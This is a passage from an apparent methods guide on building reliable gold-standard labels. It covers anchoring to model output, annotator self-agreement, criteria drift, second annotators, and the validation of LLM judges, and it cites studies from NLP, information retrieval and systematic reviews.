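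The slight fall is mildly reassuring, but it comes from two people and 40 texts, and Langner and colleagues don't report its size or say whether the blind round used new texts. If it used the same ones, the annotators had already seen the model's answers. Agreement on the "yes" labels was 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and each annotator, and 0.79 between the two annotators. Each annotator therefore agreed slightly more with the model than with the other annotator. This could be due to anchoring, or to the model's labels being less noisy because they combined three runs.

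Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. Some anchoring may be acceptable if a team wants usable training data, but finding out how far to trust the model requires at least some labels from people who have not seen its answers.

### Blind checks on labels that a model had influenced

Some researchers start with labels made with a model's help and add a blind check afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studies whether a language model's criticisms help it improve its transcriptions of tables. Some of the errors the model reported were real, while others conflicted with the benchmark's correct answers. Kim labelled 48 of these reported errors with a language model's help, then labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched on 39 of the 48 (81%,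 kappa 0.65).

The nine differences weakened one of the findings. With the first labels, the transcription got worse in 13 of the 16 cases (81%) where the model acted on a criticism that conflicted with the correct answer. With the blind labels, it got worse in 13 of 20 (65%). Acting on such criticism still looked harmful, but less reliably.

Blind labels can be wrong too. Kim later marked one of the nine for rechecking and noted that the original label might have been better. As the study's author, Kim also knew the expected results. Kim acknowledges that no second person labelled the claims.

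The figures changed much more in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, language models predict research ideas, and an LLM judge decides whether a later paper carries them out. To check an earlier version of the judge, one expert labelled 80 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing its verdicts. Where the two disagreed, the expert then read the judge's verdict and reasoning and reconsidered. After reconsidering, the expert accepted 36 of the 40 pairs that the judge had called matches, which would make the judge's precision 0.90.

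In a follow-up, eight annotators worked without seeing the judge's verdicts at any stage, and the estimate fell to 0.456. Blinding may not explain the whole drop, because the annotators also changed and the sample grew from 80 pairs to 340. The eight received only brief guidance, while the judge had a detailed scoring guide with examples. They also agreed with one another so little that their labels are a weak standard for evaluating the judge. The expert's labels before and after seeing the judge's reasoning would have been the best evidence on anchoring, but Li and colleagues give only the final counts. They say that 0.90 is optimistic and decline to use it as the judge's precision, which seems right.

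### What blinding leaves in place

Hiding the tool's output does not undo an annotator's familiarity with the tool. Someone who has spent months adjusting a tool that classifies every cracked lid as a delivery problem may come to see them that way too.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, sets a stricter requirement for the annotator. In this study of AI agents that plan trips in teams, the question is whether an agent stated a wrong destination as fact or merely reported that a teammate had named it. Rodrigues first checked 50 outputs by confirming a reading prepared by a language model, and does not count this as an independent human reading. For the main human check, on 120 outputs, the annotator may not be the author and may not use a model. Rodrigues chose the outputs and wrote the instructions before running the LLM judges,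 so the judges' results could not influence either. The human labels are still pending, so it is not yet known whether they will support the judges.

Excluding the author guards against habits and hopes that can affect the labels even under blinding. Excluding models keeps the annotation blind, because an annotator who asks a chatbot about the hard items is no longer working blind, even if the chatbot is not the tool under test. In the New York data, Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so labels that are biased towards one model's answers can also raise another model's score.

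The requirement is hard to meet when the author is the only person available who understands the material. An outsider who doesn't know the subject may make more mistakes than the author's bias would cause. The team could instead have the author label the test items before building the tool. The author then can't be influenced by the tool's output, but may still want the tool to do well. Neither the requirement nor early labeling removes the annotator's personal interpretation of the material, since even an outsider without a chatbot can have one.

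The choice of items can also depend on model output, even if the annotator never sees it. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for Duolingo, a language-learning company. It records what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a child or a vegetarian. They already had labels of uneven quality but lacked the resources to redo them all, so they ran a language model on some of the sentences. They then chose about twice as many sentences where the model's labels differed from the old ones as sentences where they matched. One trained annotator for each language relabelled these sentences, making an initial judgement before seeing any model output.

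Choosing sentences this way finds mistakes efficiently but makes the test unusually hard. On the label "child", the four models that Gao and colleagues evaluated had F1 scores of 39 to 44 (out of 100) on the chosen sentences, but above 70 on the larger set these came from. Gao and colleagues describe their dataset as a deliberately difficult benchmark, not a fair sample of the sentences their company handles.

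Selection can make a tool look better as well as worse. In the forecasting study, the judge called about 1.7% of 51,770 pairs matches, but the researchers filled half of the expert's sample with these pairs to have enough to examine. The expert found 42 matches among the 80 sampled pairs, and the judge had caught 36 of them, a recall of 86% on the sample. The six it missed were 3 of the 25 borderline rejections and 3 of the 15 clear rejections. If the judge had wrongly rejected 12% to 20% of the other 98.3% of all pairs, its overall recall would be only about 7% to 12%. Counts of three are too small for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that recall on such a sample should not be taken as recall on all pairs.

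The annotator and the tool may also work from the same codebook. In the Duolingo project, a language model helped find patterns in the old labels, and experts turned these into written rules. The annotators followed the rules, and the prompts for the models under test included them. Removing the detailed rules from the prompts cut GPT-4.1's F1 on "meat-eater" from 86 to 52, though some models did slightly better on "serious" without them.

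Giving the annotator and the tool the same codebook is often fair, because a tool can't follow a definition it has never received. But if the codebook defines a category badly, both will follow the bad definition and agree. If only one of them has the codebook, they may disagree because their instructions differ, which may partly explain the disagreement between the eight annotators and the judge in the forecasting study, who had different instructions. It is probably better to give both the same rules and have someone outside the project check that the rules describe what users care about.

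### When the annotator misses something

Blinding has a cost of its own in extraction tasks, where the annotator has to find facts as well as judge them. Suppose a set of articles contains 50 relevant facts and a blind annotator finds 45. Tool A finds all 50 and makes no mistakes. Tool B finds only the 45 that the annotator found:

| | Recorded precision | Recorded recall | True precision | True recall |
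|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Tool A's five extra facts count as false because they are missing from the gold standard. Tool B misses the same facts as the annotator, so it still gets a perfect score. If the annotator had seen Tool A's output, she would probably have noticed the five facts, but she might also have accepted some plausible mistakes.

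Omissions on this scale are realistic. When Gao and colleagues compared Duolingo's old labels with the new ones, the old labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine speaker attributes, but their recall was often around 0.5, meaning that they missed about half of the cases. They missed, for example, an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the revised labels treat as evidence of a vegetarian speaker. The true rate of omissions was probably lower, because Gao and colleagues had picked sentences where a model disagreed with the old labels, and because the new rules had changed what some of the labels meant.

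A team can keep the benefits of blinding and still find such omissions by checking the disagreements after scoring. The team first saves the blind labels and the score based on them. Someone then looks up each disputed fact in the source, preferably without knowing whether the annotator or the tool recorded it, much as the fifth student compared the parsing labels. For Tool A, this check would add five facts to the gold standard and raise the precision to 100%. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the check changed the result.

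The tool's output can also anchor the person checking the labels, especially if it includes a persuasive explanation. In the Duolingo project, a senior expert reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule helps protect the expert from being swayed by the model's output, but it leaves some doubtful labels uncorrected.

Checking only the disagreements introduces another bias, because corrections to them can raise the tool's score but can't lower it. The retailer's tool matched the employee on 430 of 500 letters, a score of 86%. Suppose she rereads the other 70 and decides that the tool was right about 20 of them, which raises its score to 90%. If she and the tool had made the same mistake on 15 of the 430, the tool would be right on only 435 letters, or 87%, but nobody would find out, because nobody rereads the matching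 letters. If she also reread 100 of those at random, she would find three or four of the shared mistakes on average, provided that she recognised them the second time. That would be enough to warn her that 90% is too high.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) did the more thorough check in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with translations into formal logic that researchers use as gold standards. Two reviewers examined 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, whether or not a model had disagreed with the existing translation. They judged about 42% of the translations from each to be wrong. After they corrected these translations, the measured accuracy of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from the clearer logical vocabulary the models also received in the second test.

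GPT-4 wrote the translations in MALLS, and the dataset's creators described its test items as checked by people. If people did check these 100 items, they let 42 wrong translations through. Anchoring could explain that, but so could a hurried check.

Reviewing every translation takes a lot of work, so Brunello and colleagues also propose a procedure in which a language model examines the translations first and people review only those it flags. On the FOLIO items, this brings the share of correct translations to 90% after people have reviewed about 20% of them. But only 57.5% were correct at the start, and correcting a fifth of the items could raise that to 77.5% at most. The rest of the gain must come from the model's own translations, which nobody has reviewed. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for training data, but a team that used the result to score the same model would be comparing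 it partly with its own answers.

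## How consistent one annotator is with themselves

An annotator can check whether her labels stay consistent over time by labelling some of the items again later. Blinding keeps a tool's answers out of the gold standard but doesn't test this consistency. Relabelling is the main reliability check available to someone working alone, but few projects report doing it.

### Running the check

Suppose the retailer's employee has labelled her 500 letters. A colleague picks 100 of them at random, because the employee would probably pick memorable ones. A few weeks later the colleague hands them back in a new order, without her first labels, and she labels them again with the same codebook. The retailer then reports how often the two labels match. It has to calculate this before she corrects any mismatches, or agreement will be near 100% however careless she was.

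Relabelling doesn't replace a verification pass like Tan's, in which the annotator corrects mistakes while looking at the first labels. A project that does both should relabel first and verify afterwards.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of natural language processing papers and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 reported self-agreement. Many of the rest had no labels to check, but the number is still tiny. Where the interval was clear, annotators had mostly relabelled in the same session, when they could easily remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, partly because two earlier studies had found that consistency fell as the delay grew. Two weeks seems a sensible minimum for short texts, but someone who has spent an afternoon extracting figures from one article may remember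 it for longer.

### Identical documents, different labels

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, measured how often the same assessor judged the same text differently. They studied the test collections that researchers use to compare search engines. For each search topic, one assessor had worked through a long list of documents and marked the relevant ones. Some documents appeared twice, because websites copy each other and news agencies resend their stories, so assessors had judged some texts twice without knowing that anyone would check their consistency.

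| Collection | Duplicate pairs judged differently | Average gap when judged differently | Average gap when judged the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC 1–3 | 15% | 79 documents | 64 documents |
| News, TREC 6 | 16% | 133 | 32 |
| News, TREC 7–8 | 19% | 83 | 61 |
| Web, wt10g | 17% | 457 | 207 |
| Web, gov2 | 19% | 213 | 131 |

TREC is the Text REtrieval Conference, which runs the evaluations. The gap is the number of documents between the two copies on the assessor's list.

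The percentages leave out pairs where the assessor judged both copies irrelevant, so self-agreement across all documents was probably well above the 81% that the 19% figure might suggest. In the same counts, when a gov2 assessor marked a document relevant, they marked its duplicate irrelevant about one time in ten. A manual check found that about 3% of the "duplicates" were not true duplicates, too few to explain most of the inconsistency.

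Much of the inconsistency was in borderline cases. Assessors of the two web collections could choose "not relevant", "partially relevant" or "highly relevant", and only about 7% of the inconsistent pairs combined "not relevant" with "highly relevant". Inconsistency also varied greatly by topic. About a quarter of the topics with enough duplicates to test had more inconsistency than chance would explain, so an average over a whole gold standard can hide a category for which the annotator never really settled on criteria.

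Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, had already noticed that duplicate documents judged inconsistently lie further apart in the judging order than those judged consistently. They argued that random slips could not produce this pattern, since a slip is as likely after five documents as after five hundred, and concluded that an assessor's idea of relevance shifts during the work. The argument is good but not decisive, because memory could produce the same pattern. An assessor who remembers marking the first copy relevant will probably repeat the label, which hides any slip or doubt. Four hundred documents later, she has forgotten the label and has to decide again. In the three collections where the difference in gaps was statistically significant, both memory and a shifting idea of relevance may have contributed.

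Sanderson and colleagues also ranked 60 sets of search results using only the relevant documents from the first half of each list, then only those from the second half. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rankings based on random halves had an average tau of 0.75. Part of the difference arose because the list followed the order in which a program had collected web pages, with many PDF files near the end. When Scholer and colleagues repeated the comparison with web pages only, tau was 0.61, still lower than for any of their 1,000 random splits. A shifting standard may explain some of the remaining gap, but so may other differences between early and late pages.

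Assessors also tended to repeat the label they had just given, which is one reason to change the order of items when relabelling. When assessors on the TREC 6 topics found documents through their own searches instead of working down a fixed list, they judged only 8% of duplicate pairs differently, half the usual rate. Search results tend to put near-identical texts close together, so memory probably helped again. Grouping similar items may make a gold standard more consistent, but the annotator's self-agreement should then be measured in a separate test.

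### Experiments with relabelling

In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 online workers labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, then labelled them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different workers agreed with each other (66.7%). The researchers chose these texts because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so ordinary texts would surely have produced higher figures.

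*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports a hate speech experiment in which 22 German speakers fluent in English labelled 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Their two labels matched 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), with individuals ranging from 20% to 91.6%. Half the texts switched language between rounds. Annotators were slightly less consistent on texts that stayed in the same language (72.3%) than on those that switched (76.9%). Remembering the exact wording should have had the opposite effect, which suggests that it made little difference after two weeks.

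The annotator behind a single-annotator gold standard is usually more expert than an online worker, which may improve consistency. The hate speech paper cites a project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts reached a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. But the expert reader of Sumerian myths in Shvets was less consistent, despite having personally devised the seven categories. Across repeat annotations five weeks to ten months apart, the reader's kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. A tool that reproduced the first set of labels perfectly would have scored poorly against the next set.

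Shvets treats this variation as a feature of human interpretation, and it may be one. But the categories, such as "exchange" and "negotiation", had no definitions, and in two of the three myths the reader often started the same category one step earlier or later than before. A rule about where a negotiation begins might have removed some of the variation, though one reader and three myths are too few to establish how much.

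A changed label can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label 30 dialogues for signs of social influence, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. The second time, the experts listed more consequences of giving in to the influence (3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3), while the non-experts barely changed. Annotators overall also worked faster. The experts seem to have learned something, though longer lists aren't necessarily better and a question-and-answer session after the first round may have helped. If so, low self-agreement partly reflects weak early labels, and averaging the two passes would carry half of that weakness into the final labels.

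### What a self-agreement figure implies

Take the yes-or-no question of whether a letter reports a safety hazard. Suppose the employee has a settled answer for each letter, but on each pass she flips it by accident with probability *e*. Her two labels match if she flips neither, with probability (1 − *e*)², or both, with probability *e*². Self-agreement is therefore

*s* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

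If *s* is the annotator's self-agreement, her flip rate is *e* = (1 − √(2*s* − 1)) / 2. Self-agreement of 95% means she flips about 2.6% of her labels on each pass, roughly half the rate of mismatches, because either pass could be wrong. At 90% the flip rate is 5.3%, and at 75% it is 14.6%.

The sample must be large enough to support such a figure. If 95 of 100 relabelled letters match, the 95% confidence interval for self-agreement is about 89% to 98%, so the flip rate could be from 1% to 6%.

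The formula also assumes that every letter is equally easy to get wrong. Suppose instead that 10% of the letters are so ambiguous that her label is a coin toss, and that she never changes her label on the rest. Self-agreement is again 95%, but the average flip rate is 5%, nearly twice what the formula gives. Whenever some items are harder than others, the formula gives only a minimum for the average flip rate.

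Memory also lowers the estimated flip rate. If an annotator flips 10% of labels, her self-agreement should be 82%. If she remembers half of her earlier answers and repeats them, her self-agreement rises to 91%, and the formula gives a flip rate of 4.7%.

Random flips can't bring self-agreement below 50%, so the hate speech annotator's score of 20% must have another cause. The researchers varied the order of the response options, and perhaps this person misread them in one of the rounds. Changes that mostly run in one direction are another sign that the flips are not random. If the employee changes 12 labels from "no" to "yes" and only one from "yes" to "no", her standard has probably loosened.

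The flip rate also doesn't measure personal interpretations that the annotator applies consistently. If she never counts a burning smell as a hazard, letters that mention one could make up a tenth of the total and her self-agreement could still be 100%.

### Separating slips from sincere judgements

When an annotator's two passes disagree, the labels alone don't show whether one was a slip or the annotator could defend both, so it helps to ask for reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later analysed and write a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same annotators read all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations.

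Chew and colleagues use these verdicts to define error in a second way. They count a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejects the explanation, not whenever it differs from the consensus. Such a label was probably a slip, whereas one that the annotator upholds was a sincere judgement, even if everyone else disagrees with it.

The two definitions of error give opposite results for ambiguous items. These items had much higher odds of an error when judged against the consensus, but about a third lower odds when judged by the annotator's own later verdict (odds ratio 0.68). So annotators were more likely to stand by their labels on the same items where they were more likely to differ from the others. An annotator working alone would presumably be just as sure of those labels and would have no consensus to check them against.

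Annotators who later rejected their own explanations may have changed their minds rather than slipped the first time. They saw their colleagues' explanations alongside their own, and a good argument for another label could have persuaded them. When Chew and colleagues modelled who accepted whose explanations, annotators differed far more in how readily they accepted explanations (a standard deviation of 1.08) than in how acceptable others found theirs (0.13). Someone who rejects few of their own explanations may therefore be a lenient reviewer. Self-review also missed many explanations that others rejected. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that someone rejected, 92 were rejected only by annotators other than the writer.

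Even so, a lone annotator could use the method with little extra work. The employee writes a short reason for each label in the sample, relabels those letters blind a few weeks later, and only then reads her old reasons for the labels that changed. If a reason no longer makes sense to her, she treats that label as a slip and corrects it. If the reasons for both labels still seem sound, the letter is ambiguous or the codebook has a gap, and she should record that instead of just choosing one label.

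### When reading changes the standard

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named criteria drift, which Husain and Shankar expect in product teams. For that study, Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Several participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and several reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

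One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they no longer thought was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This would raise self-agreement but make the labels a less accurate record of what the participant believed.

A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes can't show whether grading criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would fix the problem, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model brings new outputs. This is a particular worry when grading outputs. The retailer's letters stay the same when it changes its tool, so the employee can finish learning about them. Someone who grades the tool's replies to customers may have to rethink what a good reply is after every upgrade, and then grades from before and after the upgrade will not be comparable.

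In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate six research ideas from an AI system in each of two rounds, on a ten-point scale. The system adapted to the researchers' tastes between rounds, and its average rating rose by 0.29. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both rounds, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that it would return. The rating of that unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, Zhang, Wang and Chen found no sign of improvement in the system.

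The paper is a useful warning, but its title slightly overstates the findings. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, so the average standard may not have changed. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is stronger. The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. A lone grader would therefore learn almost nothing from rating one item twice. With 20 repeated items, the average change would only have to exceed about one point, if the errors were independent.

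Repeating control items takes little enough work to be done routinely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested language models as essay graders, reports that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of five shifts between model versions. A human grader might start to recognise the items, so she would need a larger set or longer gaps between rounds of scoring.

A pilot like Tan's, followed by a frozen codebook, can prevent much of the drift. One of the practitioners wanted the software to make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which seems low for varied material. But an annotator can still apply frozen rules differently in week three, so after finishing she should relabel the earliest items without looking at her first answers. If the employee relabels her first 50 letters and nearly all the changes go from "delivery" to "product fault", she should continue through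 the later letters until the changes stop. If the changes show no such pattern, using all the new labels would only replace old mistakes with new ones, so she should decide each changed letter again with the codebook open.

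## What changes when a second person labels the same items

When one employee has labelled a set of letters, a colleague who labels them independently can expose where her labels depend on a personal reading, unless he shares that reading. If she relabelled the letters herself, she would only repeat it. But a disagreement between them doesn't show who is right, and it can have other causes, so someone also has to find out why they disagreed.

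### Ninety questions about astronomy

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests systems that propose research questions. Each system sees only astronomy papers from before a cutoff date. An LLM judge then reads the abstracts of later papers and decides whether they answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it again without resolving it, or ignored it. The judge also labels what happened to the question's premise, such as whether later evidence supported or refuted it.

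To check the judge, Mao, whom the paper classes as a non-expert, and a commissioned team of professional annotators independently labelled 90 questions from the same kind of abstracts. Neither knew which system had written a question or how any model had labelled it, and both had step-by-step decision procedures and worked examples. They chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time. About 30% would have matched by chance, so kappa was 0.17 for both the outcome and the premise. If either set of labels had been the gold standard, the other would have scored below 45%.

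Five language models labelled the same questions. These are the kappas for the outcome:

| | Mao | Professional team |
|---|---|---|
| Professional team | 0.17 | – |
| GPT-4.1 (the original judge) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The models' agreement with the professional team was low, about the same as Mao's. But the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions (kappa = 0.60). A researcher who checked the judge only against another model would have thought the labels far more reliable than the comparison with human labels suggests.

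Mao concludes that the taxonomy is underdetermined, meaning that its definitions allow too many readings. For example, a question counts as answered if later evidence "substantially" answers it, and readers differ in how sceptical they are about whether it does. One of Mao's tests of the judge, GPT-4.1, also suggests that the definitions alone don't determine the labels. When GPT-4.1 labelled the questions twice with identical instructions, its two sets of labels had a kappa above 0.9. When Mao replaced the names of the labels with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, kappa fell to 0.57.

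The human evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than it could be. One of the two annotators was a non-expert who agreed poorly with everyone, so some of the disagreement may reflect a lack of skill. A second professional team would have helped to settle this. But one weak annotator is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because the professional team also agreed poorly with every model. On the 31 questions where the team was most confident, its agreement with the original judge was only 0.11.

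Mao therefore treats absolute rates as dependent on the rater. If GPT-4.1 finds that later papers answered 39% of a system's questions, that figure depends on what GPT-4.1 counts as an answer. Comparisons between systems could be more reliable, because a strict rater may be equally strict with all of them. Mao checked four such comparisons under three judges, using 40 random questions from each of four systems. Nine of the 12 results held, and the other three were ties in which the judge gave no question the relevant label.

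This is encouraging, but all three judges were OpenAI models, and no person labelled that sample. The 90 questions can't make up for this, because Mao selected them to have a similar mix of outcomes for each system, which removes the differences between systems that a comparison would measure. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied much more thoroughly whether rankings stay the same when a different person does the labelling.

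### When two people read different versions

Agreement can be low even when the definitions are clear. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) studies models that can request tools, such as a program that tests code. Sometimes a model writes a request but the surrounding software fails to recognise it and records nothing. Wang and Sang wrote a pattern-matching classifier to count these lost requests, and two people labelled a sample of 98 outputs to check the classifier.

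The two annotators disagreed on 12 of the 97 outputs they both labeled, and kappa was 0.736. But the first annotator had worked from a document that cut outputs off at 2,400 characters, while the second had the full stored text. Eleven of the disagreements were on the 35 outputs that differed between the two documents. On the 62 outputs that were identical, the annotators disagreed only once, and kappa was 0.967.

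The cut-off explains only part of this. Wang and Sang looked at 12 outputs in which the classifier had found a request and the first annotator had not. In one, the request came after the cut. In the other 11, it followed a block of code in the middle of the text, and the annotator had apparently taken the code for the model's answer and stopped reading. The 62 identical outputs were also shorter, so they were probably easier to label, and 0.967 may be slightly too high. Even so, most of the trouble seems to have come from what the annotators were shown and how they read it. Giving them the complete document and telling them to read to the end might have helped, but a better definition of a request would not have helped much.

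The classifier's precision depended heavily on whose labels counted as correct. It had marked 40 of the outputs as clear requests:

| Labels treated as correct | Classifier's precision |
|---|---|
| First annotator | 70% |
| First annotator, after a recheck of disagreements with the classifier | 95% |
| Second annotator | 97.5% |
| Both annotators, with a third person settling disagreements | 90% |

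With only one annotator, Wang and Sang could have reported either 70% or 97.5%, depending on which annotator they used. The 95% came from a one-sided recheck of the kind that would inflate the score of the retailer's tool. They rechecked the 13 outputs where the first annotator and the classifier disagreed, and ten labels changed, all in the classifier's favour. For the final labels, they sent a third person all 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. Without seeing anyone's labels, this person disagreed with the classifier on six.

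### One or two people extracting data

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A systematic review pools the results of earlier trials, so it depends on someone copying figures out of each report. Tan's annotator did similar work with 52 articles.

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, 2006) compared two procedures on trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In double extraction, two reviewers worked independently and then resolved their differences. In single extraction, one reviewer extracted the data and another verified them. Single extraction led to 21.7% more errors but took 36.1% less time. For most outcomes, the two procedures gave similar pooled estimates of the treatment's effect.

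"Single" extraction is a misleading name, because a second person checks the work. The results are therefore not direct evidence about someone who extracts everything alone, who would presumably make more errors than either pair. They suggest that a second person catches more errors by starting afresh than by checking a finished record, as we would expect if seeing the record biases the checker towards it.

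The rest of the evidence is patchy. For *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) searched the literature up to the end of 2016 and found only one study that compared extraction methods. The studies they reviewed had error rates of up to 50%. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a trial of extraction software, cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, regardless of experience, with any small discrepancy from the reference counted as an error. In the protocol's own pilot data, however, less experienced people made more errors, and numerical results were the worst affected.

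A second person does not remove all the errors either, because two people can overlook the same footnote. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from reports of drug trials and of trials of other treatments, and then cross-checked the results.

Two extractors can differ without either making an error. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, which looks at reviews of hip replacement surgery, separates errors from differences of selection. For example, if a trial reports complications at six weeks and at one year, two reviewers may each correctly copy a different figure. If the gold standard holds only one figure, the other will be scored as an error.

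### Error or legitimate variation

Annotators traditionally resolve disagreements by comparing their labels, discussing the differences, revising the guidelines and settling on one answer. Aroyo and Welty argued against this in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (Li, Good and Su, 2015) shares their view, which it summarizes as saying that disagreement is unavoidable and carries useful information about the material. Aroyo and Welty have used disagreement to measure how clear a sentence is, and to give unclear sentences less weight when training and scoring software.

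Li, Good and Su tested the idea on a medical gold standard in which three experts had labelled whether a text links a drug to a disease. The published version includes only links that at least two experts had marked. The researchers showed each of 60 sentences from it to ten online workers who had passed a quiz. On the 20 sentences where all three experts had agreed, the workers' preferred answer always matched the experts', and agreement among the workers averaged 92%. Agreement among the workers averaged 50% on the other 40, where only two experts had agreed.

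The same sentences divided both groups, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Labels from a single annotator would not have revealed this disagreement. On 40 of the 60 sentences, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two, so each expert departed from the published label on about 13 sentences on average.

Yet the experts had also made plain mistakes. One sentence stated that prenatal exposure to a group of sedatives "has been suggested to contribute" to certain birth defects. The gold standard recorded no claimed link, while the workers chose "speculative", which is surely right. Another sentence stated that switching patients from one drug to another could result in blood clots. The guidelines didn't cover how to label the first drug on its own, so the experts and the workers could both defend their answers.

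How much disagreement is legitimate depends on the task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) cites Plank (2022) to point out that people usually agree on whether a picture contains a cat, while judging whether a text is toxic is far more subjective. The paper's own task is closer to judging toxicity. Students labelled sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed an evaluation, and if so whether it concerned feelings, people's conduct or the quality of things. Each talk had two student annotators, and a senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences served as the gold standard.

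In talks about entertainment, the two students agreed with each other comparatively well about which sentences were evaluative. With the senior researcher's labels included, agreement was among the lowest of any field. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that the students' shared decisions could be inaccurate by the gold standard. The students had taken the same class and could have picked up the same misunderstanding. But the senior researcher may instead have had an unusual reading, which would produce the same numbers, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a gold standard made by one person.

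Imamovic and colleagues give the example "We have knowledge." The senior researcher and one student labelled the sentence evaluative, and the other student labelled it factual. The paper attributes the second student's answer to something like fatigue, although it admits that the sentence looks purely factual. The factual label seems perfectly good, but it is easy to treat a different reading as a lapse once one person's labels are called gold.

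Both sides of the dispute are right about some items, so it makes little sense to apply one view to a whole dataset. A label based on a misread number should be corrected. If two annotators can each give a sound reason for their label, as with the cracked kettle lid, it is better to keep both labels and give the tool credit for matching either, unless the retailer has a policy that determines which is right.

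### Bringing in a separate pair

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* proposes a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. Two people who did not help create the gold standard label a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. The method treats their departures from the gold standard as a measure of ambiguity. In the test of the method, two graduate students in education labelled 40 items for each of four tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student has said.

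The categories in these tasks have an order, so the method treats near misses and larger errors separately. For each kind, let *h* be the share of items on which the people depart from the gold standard and *m* the share on which the model does. The method divides the model's error into two parts:

task-driven error = *hm* / (*h* + *m*)

model-specific error = *m*² / (*h* + *m*)

If the human annotators' labels differ from the gold standard on 10% of items and the model's differ on 30%, then 7.5 percentage points of the model's error come from the task and 22.5 from the model itself.

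The study found that moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced model-specific error and left task-driven error almost unchanged. It presents this as support for the method, but the formula nearly guarantees the result. If a better model's labels differ from the gold standard on 20% of items instead of 30%, task-driven error falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 points. The other 9.2 points of improvement count as model-specific, regardless of which items improved. The method also assumes the gold standard is correct, so a mistake in it can look like ambiguity.

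Labels from two more people are useful even without the formula. Suppose two of the employee's colleagues independently label 40 of her letters. Where they agree with each other but not with her, she may have made a mistake or have a personal interpretation, and someone should look at the letter. Where they also disagree with each other, the letter or the codebook is probably ambiguous. With only one colleague's labels, no one could tell these cases apart. The colleagues should come from different teams if possible, because teammates may share a labeling habit.

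### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use extra annotators to decide whether a language model can replace human ones. The standard test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. For each person, it compares how well that person and the model agree with the other people on each item. This comparison is impossible with only one annotator, so Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for projects with a single expert, which compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels.

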